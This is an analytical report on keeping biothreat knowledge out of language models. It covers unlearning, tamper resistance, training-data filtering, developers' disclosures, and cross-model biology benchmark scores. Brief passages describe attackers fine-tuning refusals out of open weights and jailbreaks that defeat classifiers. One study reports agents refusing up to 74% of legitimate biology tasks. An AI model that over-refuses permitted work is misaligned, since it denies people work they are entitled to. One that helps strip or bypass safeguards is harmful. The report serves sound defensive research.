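### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper resistance is the amount of adversarial fine-tuning that a safeguard withstands before it fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a training method meant to increase it. The researchers applied TAR to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct after an initial round of unlearning. During training, TAR simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on hazardous text, measures how far the attack succeeded, and adjusts the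 pre-attack weights so that the same attack would work less well. A second loss term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was, much as in RMU.

Tamirisa and colleagues had the most success when they rewarded the model for being uncertain about hazardous text after each simulated attack. The model eventually resisted the attacker from start to finish. Rewarding it for increasing the attacker's prediction error, the more obvious measure, worked less well because the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

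Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this cycle 750 times with simulated attacks of 64 steps. Running the attacks separately would take at least 48,000 steps of fine-tuning, around a hundred times as many as RMU's longest run, but they used a shortcut to sample attacks with less computation. They then tested the finished model against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, which raised its average score on WMDP-Bio from 28.1% to 35.2%. The same attacks raised the average score of a model unlearned with RMU from 31.2% to 64.9%, close to the unprotected model's 70.5%.

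TAR greatly reduced the model's general ability. The model's score on MMLU questions outside the target subject fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, whereas with RMU it fell only to 65.8%. Few developers would accept a loss of almost 13 points in a product. TAR also held up less well against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the attacks used in its training, so its average score is weak evidence of how well it would resist a new kind of attack.

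### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

In the Korean experiment, hidden knowledge survived in weights that had once been trained on Korean, but the model with random starting weights never acquired it. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed unlearning first and then distilling, which means training a new model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of an existing one, the teacher. The student learns from these predictions rather than directly from the text. If unlearning has made the predictions uninformative on hazardous passages, the student learns little from those passages, even if they are still in the data.

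The developer can therefore use this method without finding every hazardous document. It needs a large amount of unlabelled text for the student, but only enough labelled text to unlearn the subject in the teacher, and in these experiments that was less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The students relearned the removed skill much more slowly than the unlearned teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data.

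Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version, called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × b × random noise

The student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model when m is 0, and from scratch when m and b are both 1. Values in between keep some of the old weights' structure, so the repair takes less computation but more hidden knowledge may survive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. Because that is still most of the computation needed to train a new model, the method is more attractive to a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one and only has to add an unlearning step beforehand.

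Korean made up half the training data in the language experiment, while hazardous biology is a tiny part of a commercial model's data and is mixed with ordinary biology. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, which is closer to the real problem. The teacher's faults also carry over to the student. When they used RMU on the arithmetic model, it scored only 62% on the addition and subtraction they wanted to keep, compared with 80% for another unlearning method, and the student distilled from it resisted relearning less well.

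### Keeping the knowledge in removable weights

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves some of a model's weights for a subject that the developer wants to remove. During pretraining, text labelled as belonging to that subject updates only the reserved weights, which the developer can later remove. SGTM is not strictly unlearning, because the developer has to set it up before a full pretraining run on labelled text.

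SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. When a filter misses a hazardous document, training on that document updates weights throughout the model. With SGTM, unlabelled text on the target subject still mostly updates the reserved weights, apparently because those weights already handle the subject. This could matter a lot in practice, given how sensitive Rathi and Radford found filters to be to labelling mistakes.

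In a test on Wikipedia, SGTM struck a better balance between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than either a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, or a strict one, which also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. The test measured how badly the model predicted biology text, which does not directly show what questions it could answer. Ordinary biology on Wikipedia is also far easier to label than hazardous biology in a commercial training dataset.

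### Newer methods in 2026

Newer methods mostly try to make unlearning more precise. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a mathematical projection to limit how far the removal interferes with knowledge the model should keep, but its results still show a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and preserving general ability. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses the model's own unsupported or unstable answers to find where to intervene, and reports WMDP scores close to chance with less damage to MMLU scores than more aggressive methods cause. Better precision would be valuable, given the damage RMU did to virology knowledge. But the method that changed no weights also achieved a low WMDP score and a high MMLU score, so these results don't establish whether the hazardous knowledge is gone.

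### Unlearning compared with filtering

Whether filtering or unlearning takes less computation depends on whether the model already exists. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that filtering adds less than 1% to the computation for training a new model. For an existing model, filtering means repeating the training, while unlearning with RMU takes a few hundred updates. Unlearning's advantage shrinks as developers ask for more robustness. UNDO at its strongest setting takes most of the computation of a retraining run, so a developer might prefer to filter the data and start again.

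Unlearning can also target knowledge that a model gains after pretraining. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data, and a customer could use this to teach the model hazardous biology. A pretraining filter has no effect on that data, but Li and colleagues point out that the developer can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model.

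Neither approach is clearly more precise. RMU lowered its three models' MMLU scores by one to two points, and O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered scores by about as much. Both reduce performance most in the subjects closest to the target. A filter is easier to inspect, because the developer can read the deleted documents and see what the model missed. RMU leaves no such list, but it is much easier to adjust, because a developer can try dozens of settings on a finished model, whereas testing each new filter threshold requires training another model.

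Unlearning also leaves the developer with two models, the original and the altered one. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned version and letting approved scientists, such as virologists, use the original under strict conditions. This requires the developer to verify who its users are and to keep the original weights from leaking. A developer that filters has only the model without the knowledge, and would have to train a second one to give scientists the same access.

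## Which developers remove biothreat knowledge, which do not, and why?

AI developers' own model cards, system cards and technical reports are the best public record of what they removed from a model's training data, but these documents often give the subject only a sentence or two. A developer that mentions no filter may still use one. Developers may also publish research on filtering without ever applying the method to a product.

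OpenAI makes the clearest statement in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which says the company filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for two open-weight models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describe the training data for the company's current flagship in much more general terms. Anthropic (2026) mentions filtering on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises each Claude model, but does not say what it removed. Reflection names several filters for Beam, none of them for biology. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta's case for releasing its coding model, Code World Model (CWM), does not rely on a filter.

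In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Developer and model | Weights | Date | What the developer states | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Open | August 2025 | A CBRN filter | Model card, OpenAI |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Closed | September 2026 | General filtering for quality, safety, illegal content and personal data | System card, OpenAI; EU summary, OpenAI |
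| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Closed | September and October 2026 | General filtering, purpose not given | Transparency Hub, Anthropic |
| Reflection: Beam | Open | 2026 | General filtering for duplicates, personal data and sexual content | Technical report, Reflection |
| Meta: CWM | Open | May 2026 | No filter in its case for release | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |

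The table does not cover Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba, so it is not evidence of whether they filter.

### The gpt-oss filter

OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss models, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, on trillions of tokens of text that emphasised science, coding and general knowledge. It says it filtered this text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. This is evidence that OpenAI filtered GPT-4o's training data too.

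*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, reports that the company also roughly halved the amount of training text it used from several biology-related datasets. This is cruder than filtering because it reduces harmless and hazardous biology alike. A model would probably still learn a fact that appears in many documents, but might not learn one that appears in only a few.

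OpenAI both filtered gpt-oss's training data and reduced the share of biology text in it, so the model is a poor test of either measure. If it does badly on a biology question, nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter removed the answer, the model only partly learned it because it saw less biology text, or the model would have got it wrong anyway.

OpenAI does not report how much text the filter removed, what it counts as hazardous or how strict a threshold it chose. OpenAI mentions the filter only in the card's discussion of pretraining, so it is unclear whether the company screened the science problems used in post-training. Reusing the filter meant OpenAI did not have to build another, but the original was built for a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers. Apart from the reduced biology datasets, OpenAI describes no stricter treatment for the open release, where a missed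 document matters more because the company cannot add a classifier later.

### OpenAI's later models

In the training data section of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says only that it filtered the data through its processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information. It does not repeat the CBRN statement there.

The public summary is longer because it follows a template under the European Union's AI Act. In it, OpenAI says it curated and filtered the text "for quality and safety". "Safety" could include biosecurity, but it could also mean only violent or sexual material. OpenAI also describes screening for content illegal under EU law, using keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. This screening probably removes little biothreat proxy knowledge, most of which scientists publish legally in journals. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the template's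 last field, which is optional and asks for other information about data processing, such as a biology filter.

The summary gives some idea of how much a biology filter would have to cover. Astra's text data exceeds 10 trillion tokens, and the main sources OpenAI crawled include academic, research and patent repositories. OpenAI also generated training data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and specialised models, some from other companies. If any of those models had learned hazardous biology, filtering only web pages might not keep it out of Astra.

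None of this shows that OpenAI dropped the filter. The company has reused it once and could easily have done so again, and a general phrase such as "filtered for safety" would include it. A regulator who needs to know whether OpenAI used the filter for Astra should treat this as unconfirmed and ask the company.

### What Anthropic means by "classification"

Anthropic describes its data filtering in nearly the same sentence for all its recent models. On its Transparency Hub, it says it used several data cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification", for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It used the same words in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Deduplication removes repeated text. Classification could mean sorting pages by quality, detecting spam or finding text about weapons.

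A commenter on an online forum has claimed that Anthropic filtered CBRN text from Opus 4's data, hoping to keep the model below one of its risk thresholds. The card's description of the data neither supports nor contradicts this claim. The experiment by Chen and colleagues does not support it either. In that experiment, Anthropic trained small research models on filtered data, and the company has not said that it used the same filter for a Claude model.

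Anthropic does not assume that its models lack dangerous knowledge, regardless of what it filters. It places all three 5.5 models at a level it calls CB-1, which means that a person with only modest technical training could get substantial help from them in making an existing type of chemical or biological weapon. It therefore relies on protection outside the model, deploying all three with automated classifiers meant to detect and block requests for such help. The CB-1 rating does not prove that Anthropic left biothreat knowledge in the models, because a filtered model could in principle still reach that level by reasoning from ordinary science or finding documents online.

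### Beam and Code World Model

Reflection says Beam's safety training combined filtering harmful content from the pretraining data with safety-focused post-training, but none of the filtering steps it lists covers dangerous biology. It removed duplicate and near-duplicate passages to make the model less likely to memorise them, removed or redacted personal data, and filtered out sexual content. Reflection says its future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which implies that Beam's did not.

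Reflection presents personal data and sexual content as examples of what its automated filters covered, so the list may be incomplete. But a developer that had filtered for biological weapons would have had strong reason to mention it in a chapter on systemic risks. Based on the available description, Beam probably learned whatever hazardous biology its training data contained. If so, its main protection is the refusal training that Reflection added afterwards, which anyone with the weights can try to remove.

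Reflection justifies the release by comparing Beam with 12 other open-weight models. It rates Beam's effect on biological weapons as "Limited" under its safety framework, which means that it sees no material expansion of the threat relative to comparable open-weight models.

Meta makes much the same case for CWM, a coding model with 32 billion weights that is not its newest model. It found that CWM performed at or below the level of Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b in biology and chemistry, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk. This argument doesn't depend on Meta having removed biothreat knowledge. The safety case doesn't mention a filter, but that is only weak evidence that Meta used none, because it describes how it built CWM in a separate technical report.

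### Does anyone ship an unlearned model?

In the training-data statements in the table, none of the four developers mentions unlearning or claims to have erased biothreat knowledge from a finished product. Anthropic comes closest to addressing the question in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes research with the company AE Studio on GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules). This method stores sensitive knowledge in parts of a model that the developer can delete. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

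This is unsurprising given the weaknesses of unlearning. The GRAM researchers also found that a small amount of fine-tuning restored what an unlearning technique had suppressed. In addition, the developer of a closed model can already block dangerous answers with a classifier. However, no developer in the table gives these as its reasons.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

OpenAI says it treats open-weight models differently from its closed ones because, once the weights are released, a determined attacker can fine-tune the model to bypass refusals or to do harm, and the company can neither add protections nor revoke access. It also warns businesses that build on gpt-oss that they may have to add their own safeguards, which an attacker will not do. If the released model lacks the dangerous knowledge, however, every copy of it does too.

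A developer can reply that filtering one open model achieves little if an attacker can download another instead. OpenAI's results support this. It adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and found that, on most of its biology evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned model's results without such training.

Meta and Reflection rely on this argument, which is reasonable for a single release. But each model released on these grounds becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison, as gpt-oss-120b did for both CWM and Beam. If every developer allows itself a small improvement over its competitors, open models can become much more capable in biology without any single release looking like a large step. Comparison with other models also gives a developer no reason to filter first, because most of the benefit would appear only after the others filter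 too.

### Closed models can use classifiers

Anthropic prefers to screen its models' inputs and outputs. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards there, wrote on X that the company had looked into filtering chemical and biological weapons content out of training data but decided not to rely on it. He argues that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for this content, protect well against misuse and adapt to new threats more easily than filtering does.

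Protections outside the training data have the advantage of being adaptable. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes how the company looks for new jailbreaks through monitoring and a bug bounty, generates similar synthetic ones, and trains a new classifier on the results. A developer that finds a gap in its pretraining filter would have to train the model again. These protections can also differ between users. OpenAI says it can make GPT-6 Astra more cautious about dual-use subjects for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, whereas a filter removes the same knowledge for everyone.

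Classifiers help only while the developer controls the model and attackers fail to get around them. In its May 2025 report on these safeguards, Anthropic says they could fail if someone develops or obtains a universal jailbreak (one that works across many forbidden questions), exploits an exemption granted to trusted users, or steals the weights. Anthropic considers these unlikely. It is less confident about threats that require only a little guidance, and about routes to a weapon that it did not focus on.

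Filtering would help most when a model is jailbroken or its weights are stolen. Wei acknowledges that a developer would not have to worry about either if its model knew little about biothreats. A company can use both filtering and classifiers, which would tend to fail in different circumstances. The case for relying on classifiers alone therefore depends on whether the drawbacks of adding a filter outweigh the extra protection.

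### Biologists need much of the same knowledge

For Wei, the main drawback of removing this knowledge is the harm to science. He says making a model truly unhelpful to a weapon-maker would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and he is not sure the reduction in risk would outweigh the loss to beneficial research. Anthropic considers the customers who use its models for biology. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of its models, cites Benchling, a maker of laboratory software that uses Claude to help researchers organise their data, and Biomni, which uses Claude to speed up bioinformatics and automate experimental design.

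The best reply is that a careful filter doesn't have to remove so much. A researcher who worked on *Deep Ignorance* told Wei that replacing the deleted documents with more general biology had prevented most of the loss in harmless knowledge. The team's filtered models showed no notable drop on the biology questions in MMLU. Token filtering, which Rathi and Radford tested on medicine, should allow even more precise removal.

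That reply holds up better for students than for virologists, because MMLU tests college-level biology, while Benchling's customers work at the forefront of their field, where useful and hazardous knowledge are hardest to separate. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher accepts that a filtered model might be useful only up to about the first year of a PhD, but thinks that would be enough for nearly everyone.

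OpenAI's results with gpt-oss are mildly encouraging. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3, one of its best closed models at the time, on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, despite the filter and the reduced biology datasets. Health conversations are very different from pathogen research, though, and OpenAI gives no score for an unfiltered version of the same model.

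Classifiers limit legitimate scientific use too. Anthropic says in *Activating ASL3 protections* that its safeguards may occasionally affect legitimate queries. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added broader safeguards that also limit access to biology research capabilities with both good and harmful uses. A fair comparison would weigh the biology capabilities that users lose to filtering against those they already lose to classifiers. Classifiers have the advantage that a developer can lift them for a scientist whose identity it has checked.

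### Training again is expensive

Applying a filter takes less than 1% of the computation for training, as O'Brien and colleagues estimated, but the developer has to apply it beforehand. For a model that already exists, the price is another training run. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, repeating that run would cost

2,100,000 × $2 = $4.2 million

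before staff and failed attempts, for a model that was never among the largest.

A developer that also wants a version for approved laboratories would have to pay for a second model, which Anthropic considers too expensive for frontier models.

The *Deep Ignorance* researcher proposes a cheaper arrangement. The developer would pretrain a single model on filtered data and copy it after midtraining. One copy would go through normal post-training and serve more than 99% of users. The other would train further on the deleted documents and then serve registered biologists. Only this further training, which is much shorter than pretraining, would be extra. The arrangement seems feasible, because a filtered model can learn the missing subject from enough text. It is unknown how much text and computation a filtered frontier model would need to catch up with one that learned the subject from the start.

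GRAM is meant to give the same flexibility from a single training run. It works much like SGTM, but the developer adds a separate group of removable neurons for each sensitive subject. The developer can then, for example, delete the virology group from the public version and keep it in the version for a trusted laboratory. With four subjects, each either kept or deleted, one run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

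The researchers tested GRAM at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting a group of neurons worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the data, and the gap between the versions with and without the subject widened as the models grew. Restoring the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning was about as hard as restoring filtered knowledge. These results measure how well a model predicts text, which only indirectly indicates what help it could give. Anthropic cautions that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

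### Secrecy about training data

Some of the gaps in the table may exist because developers are reluctant to discuss training data in general. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance* at EleutherAI, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies want to keep their methods from competitors and worry about copyright claims. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic could certainly afford to filter, but that outsiders had no way of knowing whether they did.

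The secrecy extends to facts as basic as how OpenAI acquires its training data. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company a score of 0 for disclosing this for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's system card for those models lists only broad kinds of source, such as public internet pages and data from partners. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to volunteer what it removed from the data.

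Competition and copyright are better reasons for hiding the sources of data than for hiding a safety filter. OpenAI could publish the percentage of documents that its CBRN filter removed, the filter's error rates and the training stages it covered without naming any websites. It might reasonably keep the filter's keywords private, since they could point readers towards sensitive topics, but a percentage does not raise that concern. For gpt-oss, OpenAI has already disclosed that it reused a filter and halved its biology datasets, without revealing where the data came from.

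Secrecy also makes the other disagreements harder to settle. O'Brien argues in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that researchers should study pretraining much more, partly because he sees simple, promising measures that few have tried. Academic groups and non-profits can rarely afford to repeat such work at commercial scale, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to release.

### Does filtering give enough assurance?

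Wei's other objection is that filtering did not work well enough when Anthropic tried it. He writes that removing only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on the models' abilities in those areas, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. He expects the problem to grow as models use tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they have learned. Anthropic also tried filtering data related to this kind of research, but Wei says it "wasn't enough assurance against misuse".

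This seems to contradict the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues reported from the same company, but the two accounts may be compatible. A company could reasonably consider a drop of a few percentage points in a weak model promising as research but inadequate as protection for a far more capable model.

Wei gives no figures, however, and the *Deep Ignorance* researcher listed what they would need to know before accepting his conclusion. Wei doesn't say whether Anthropic used a simple list of banned terms or a pipeline with several stages, or whether it replaced the deleted documents with harmless biology. Nor does he say whether the tests were multiple-choice questions or realistic research tasks, or how much ordinary biology knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability. It is also unclear which of his conclusions come from full-scale experiments and which Anthropic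 extrapolated from smaller ones. Wei himself says that more research effort could have brought more progress.

His point about tools would apply even to a perfect filter, because a model that can search the web may find what the filter removed. The developer therefore also needs monitoring to stop it. Filtering could make even good monitoring more effective, because a model that has to search for dangerous information leaves a record of queries and documents, which is easier to notice than a fact it recalls in a single sentence. Nobody has published a test of this on a commercial model.

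Much of the disagreement is about what a filter is expected to do. Anthropic sells access to closed models and needs to be confident that almost nobody can use them to get help with a weapon, so a filter that only somewhat lowers a model's ability doesn't let Anthropic relax its other safeguards. OpenAI could not place a classifier around gpt-oss after releasing it, so even a partial reduction in what the model knew was worth having. Wei allows that the balance could differ elsewhere, and he would still consider filtering for subjects with few legitimate uses. His preferred alternative requires the developer to control the servers, and Reflection and Meta gave up that control when they released Beam and CWM.

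## How far do developers' models differ in measured biology capability?

Most developers say little about what they filter, so outsiders often look for signs of filtering in test scores. Filtering that kept a model from learning much about dangerous pathogens should make it score lower on questions about them than comparable models do. Scores do differ between developers' models, but the differences are moderate, and refusals, test settings and general ability can each produce differences as large as a filter might.

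### Thirteen open-weight models on the same tests

Reflection ran the largest comparison under uniform conditions. Before releasing Beam in 2026, it tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models on four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Each model answered every question three times at its highest reasoning setting, without tools or worked examples. One of the 13, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has a documented filter for hazardous biology.

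The table gives percentage scores for seven of the models. Where Reflection's written findings don't include an exact score, the table gives the limits implied by the rankings and ranges they do include.

| Model | MBCT (routine molecular biology) | VCT-V2, text only (practical virology) | HPCT (high-concern human pathogens) | WCB (rare expert knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 60.0 | 47.9 |
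| Qwen 3.8 Max | 59.0 | Below 52.0 | 60.0 | 43.4 |
| Inkling 1T | 51.8 | 55.5 | 48.3 to 60.0 | Below 43.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.2 to 52.3 | 56.4 | 60.7 | Below 43.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.2 to 52.3 | 52.0 | 48.3 to 60.0 | 38.2 |
| Beam | 48.5 | 52.0 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| **gpt-oss-120b (documented filter)** | 43.2 to 52.3 | Below 52.0 | 48.3 to 60.0 | Below 43.4 |
| Human reference | 33 | 21.1 | 31 | 14 |

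All 13 models, including gpt-oss-120b, beat the human reference on MBCT and HPCT. The best and worst models are 16 points apart on MBCT and 13 points apart on HPCT. The lowest HPCT score, 48.3%, is 17 points above the human reference.

A model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another. Beam came eighth on MBCT and WCB, tied for third on VCT-V2 and came first on HPCT. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led on MBCT and WCB but scored six points below GLM-5.2 in virology. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to chemical weapons, Beam scored 62.4%, near the bottom of the 13 models' range of 58.6% to 78.2%.

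Small differences mean little on tests this short. HPCT has 100 questions, so for a model that scores 60%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about five points:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

Asking each question three times reduces the random variation between runs, but not this error. The top five models on HPCT score within one point of each other, so Beam, which ranks first, is effectively tied with the other four.

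The order changes again when models have to complete a task instead of answering questions. Reflection gave each model software tools and ten DNA design problems. GLM-5.2, Inkling 1T and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on every attempt, while Beam succeeded on 82% and ranked eleventh. Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people without scientific training spent five hours writing a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, half of them using Beam and half using Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of that group's points. The trial was far too small to show which model helps novices more.

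### Closed models

SecureBio tested two of OpenAI's recent closed models before their release. OpenAI switched off the biology filters on its servers for these tests, so the scores reflect what the models know and agree to answer rather than what an ordinary user could get from them. The results for GPT-5.5 come from a version that SecureBio tested in April 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. The last row gives the highest score among the 13 open-weight models on each test.

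| Model | VCT | MBCT | HPCT | WCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0 (with images) | 56.2 | 64.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54 | About 60 | Not stated | 68 |
| Best open-weight model | 56.4 (text only) | 59.3 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

On routine molecular biology, the best open-weight model matches GPT-5.6 Sol. On WCB, which tests rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20 points higher. On HPCT, GPT-5.5 scored only about four points higher than Beam, but Reflection tested Beam on a version from July 2026, three months after SecureBio tested GPT-5.5.

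GPT-5.5 and Beam both scored 52% on the virology test, but GPT-5.5's score is from the earlier version, including its image questions, while Beam's is from only the text questions in the newer version. The matching scores therefore don't show that the two models have equal knowledge of virology.

Less evidence is available for other closed models. SecureBio reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every expert who took VCT, and that GPT-5.5 was the second. Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the MBCT questions it answered, but it refused to answer more than half of the test.

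The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a comparison by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. The article gives no biology scores, but its account fits Reflection's results, in which GLM-5.2 led in virology and came second on HPCT.

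Meta's comparison of Code World Model with three other open-weight models adds little evidence about the effect of filtering. One of the three, Qwen3-Coder, has 480 billion weights, 15 times as many as Code World Model, so Meta's model would probably score lower than Qwen3-Coder on biology tests even if neither developer had filtered anything.

### How refusals change a score

When an evaluator counts refusals as errors, a model's score is:

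score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

GPT-5.4 shows how large the effect can be. SecureBio found that it refused 35% of HPCT and did better than GPT-5.5's 64.7% on the questions it answered. If it got 65% of those right, its uncorrected score would be

0.65 × 65% ≈ 42%

GPT-5.4's score of 42% is 23 points below its accuracy on the questions it answered, a larger gap than that between the best and worst of Reflection's 13 models. The model declined to share some of its pathogen knowledge, but a regulator who saw only the 42% might conclude that OpenAI had removed a lot of it.

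Refusal-corrected scores avoid this mistake, but a model is most likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, so the corrected score is probably based on less dangerous-looking questions. For a model that rarely refuses, the correction makes little difference. Beam refused 4.9% of WCB questions, and excluding them raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth.

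It can also be hard to tell whether a model has refused. In SecureBio's tests with biological design tools, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help, then suggested a safer alternative that contained the correct answer. On one task, it included a refusal statement in every run and still earned some credit. Scoring all such responses as zero would understate the model's capability, and excluding them would discard some correct answers.

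The clearest comparison is between two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that SecureBio tested: the one OpenAI planned to release and a "railfree" one without learned refusals. On a task about getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the railfree version set a new record. The ordinary version refused outright, so an evaluator with only that version could not have measured the ability. SecureBio considers the method inconvenient to carry out, so the record does not mean a practical attack is easy.

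Reflection didn't count refusals separately on HPCT, so gpt-oss-120b may have lost some points there by refusing. On BioTIER, the test of refusals, it refused 61.3% of the prompts that a model should decline. Beam refused slightly more of them, 64.6%, and still had the highest HPCT score. BioTIER's prompts are openly risky, while HPCT's questions concern practical laboratory problems, so a model can refuse most of the BioTIER prompts and still answer most of the HPCT questions.

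Models differ much more in how often they refuse than in what they know. Of the 52 models SecureBio tested on BioTIER, the least cautious refused under 10% of the dangerous prompts and the most cautious refused nearly all of them. Refusal rates also change quickly. Over the same three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro became more cautious, GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Two evaluators who test the same closed model a few months apart can therefore get different scores even if its knowledge has stayed the same.

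Models also refuse harmless tasks. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biosecurity hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs a model and gives it tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. A system that refuses 74% of legitimate analyses would score badly on nearly any biology test, so a low score on routine biology isn't evidence of ignorance either.

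### Test settings

Scores also depend on how long a model may reason, what instructions it receives, which tools it can use and how the evaluator reads its answers. Developers often leave these details out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports against a reporting standard called STREAM and finds all of them weak at giving examples of the test material and listing the test conditions in detail.

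Formatting details can lower a model's score. Reflection asked models to give their answers after a short template that contained a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign, and the scoring program then failed to recognise their answers. Reflection corrected this for every model, but an evaluator who missed it would have marked correct answers as wrong only for the models that copied the sign.

WCB scores depend on the graders as well. Reflection used a panel of three models that it was also testing, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b. Even with an expert's marking criteria, a grader might favour answers written in its own style, and one with gaps in its biology knowledge might misjudge an unusual correct answer. Reflection's WCB scores are best compared with each other rather than with SecureBio's.

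SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 suggest how much a score can vary between versions and set-ups. The checkpoint it tested in April scored 53.2% on WCB. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol puts that model's 68% about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The higher figure probably comes from a later version or a different set-up. The April version refused about 5% of the test, which isn't enough to explain a six-point gap. OpenAI warns that its two sets of numbers for gpt-oss-120b are not exactly comparable either, because *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* uses a near-final version of the model and the model card uses the released one.

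Evaluators can also disagree about refusals. SecureBio reports that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, while Reflection found three open-weight models that refused more than 60%. Two of them, Beam and Meta's Muse Glimmer, are recent releases, but the third, gpt-oss-120b, has been available since August 2025, so either SecureBio left it out or the two set-ups gave quite different results for it.

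The best remedy is for one organisation to run every model in the same way. SecureBio has started to do this with a public dashboard of scores that covers nine companies and more than a dozen measures, using identical configurations for each evaluation. Keeping the questions secret also helps, because a model is then less likely to have seen the answers in training. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes MBCT, HPCT and WCB as non-public.

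### Size and general ability

A model can do badly on a pathogen test because it is weak overall. Reflection compared gpt-oss-120b, which dates from 2025, mostly with models from 2026. Beam has 501 billion weights, more than four times as many as gpt-oss-120b, though it uses only about 23 billion of them for each token. Newer and larger models usually know more and reason better, so even an unfiltered gpt-oss-120b would probably have scored lower than several of the other models.

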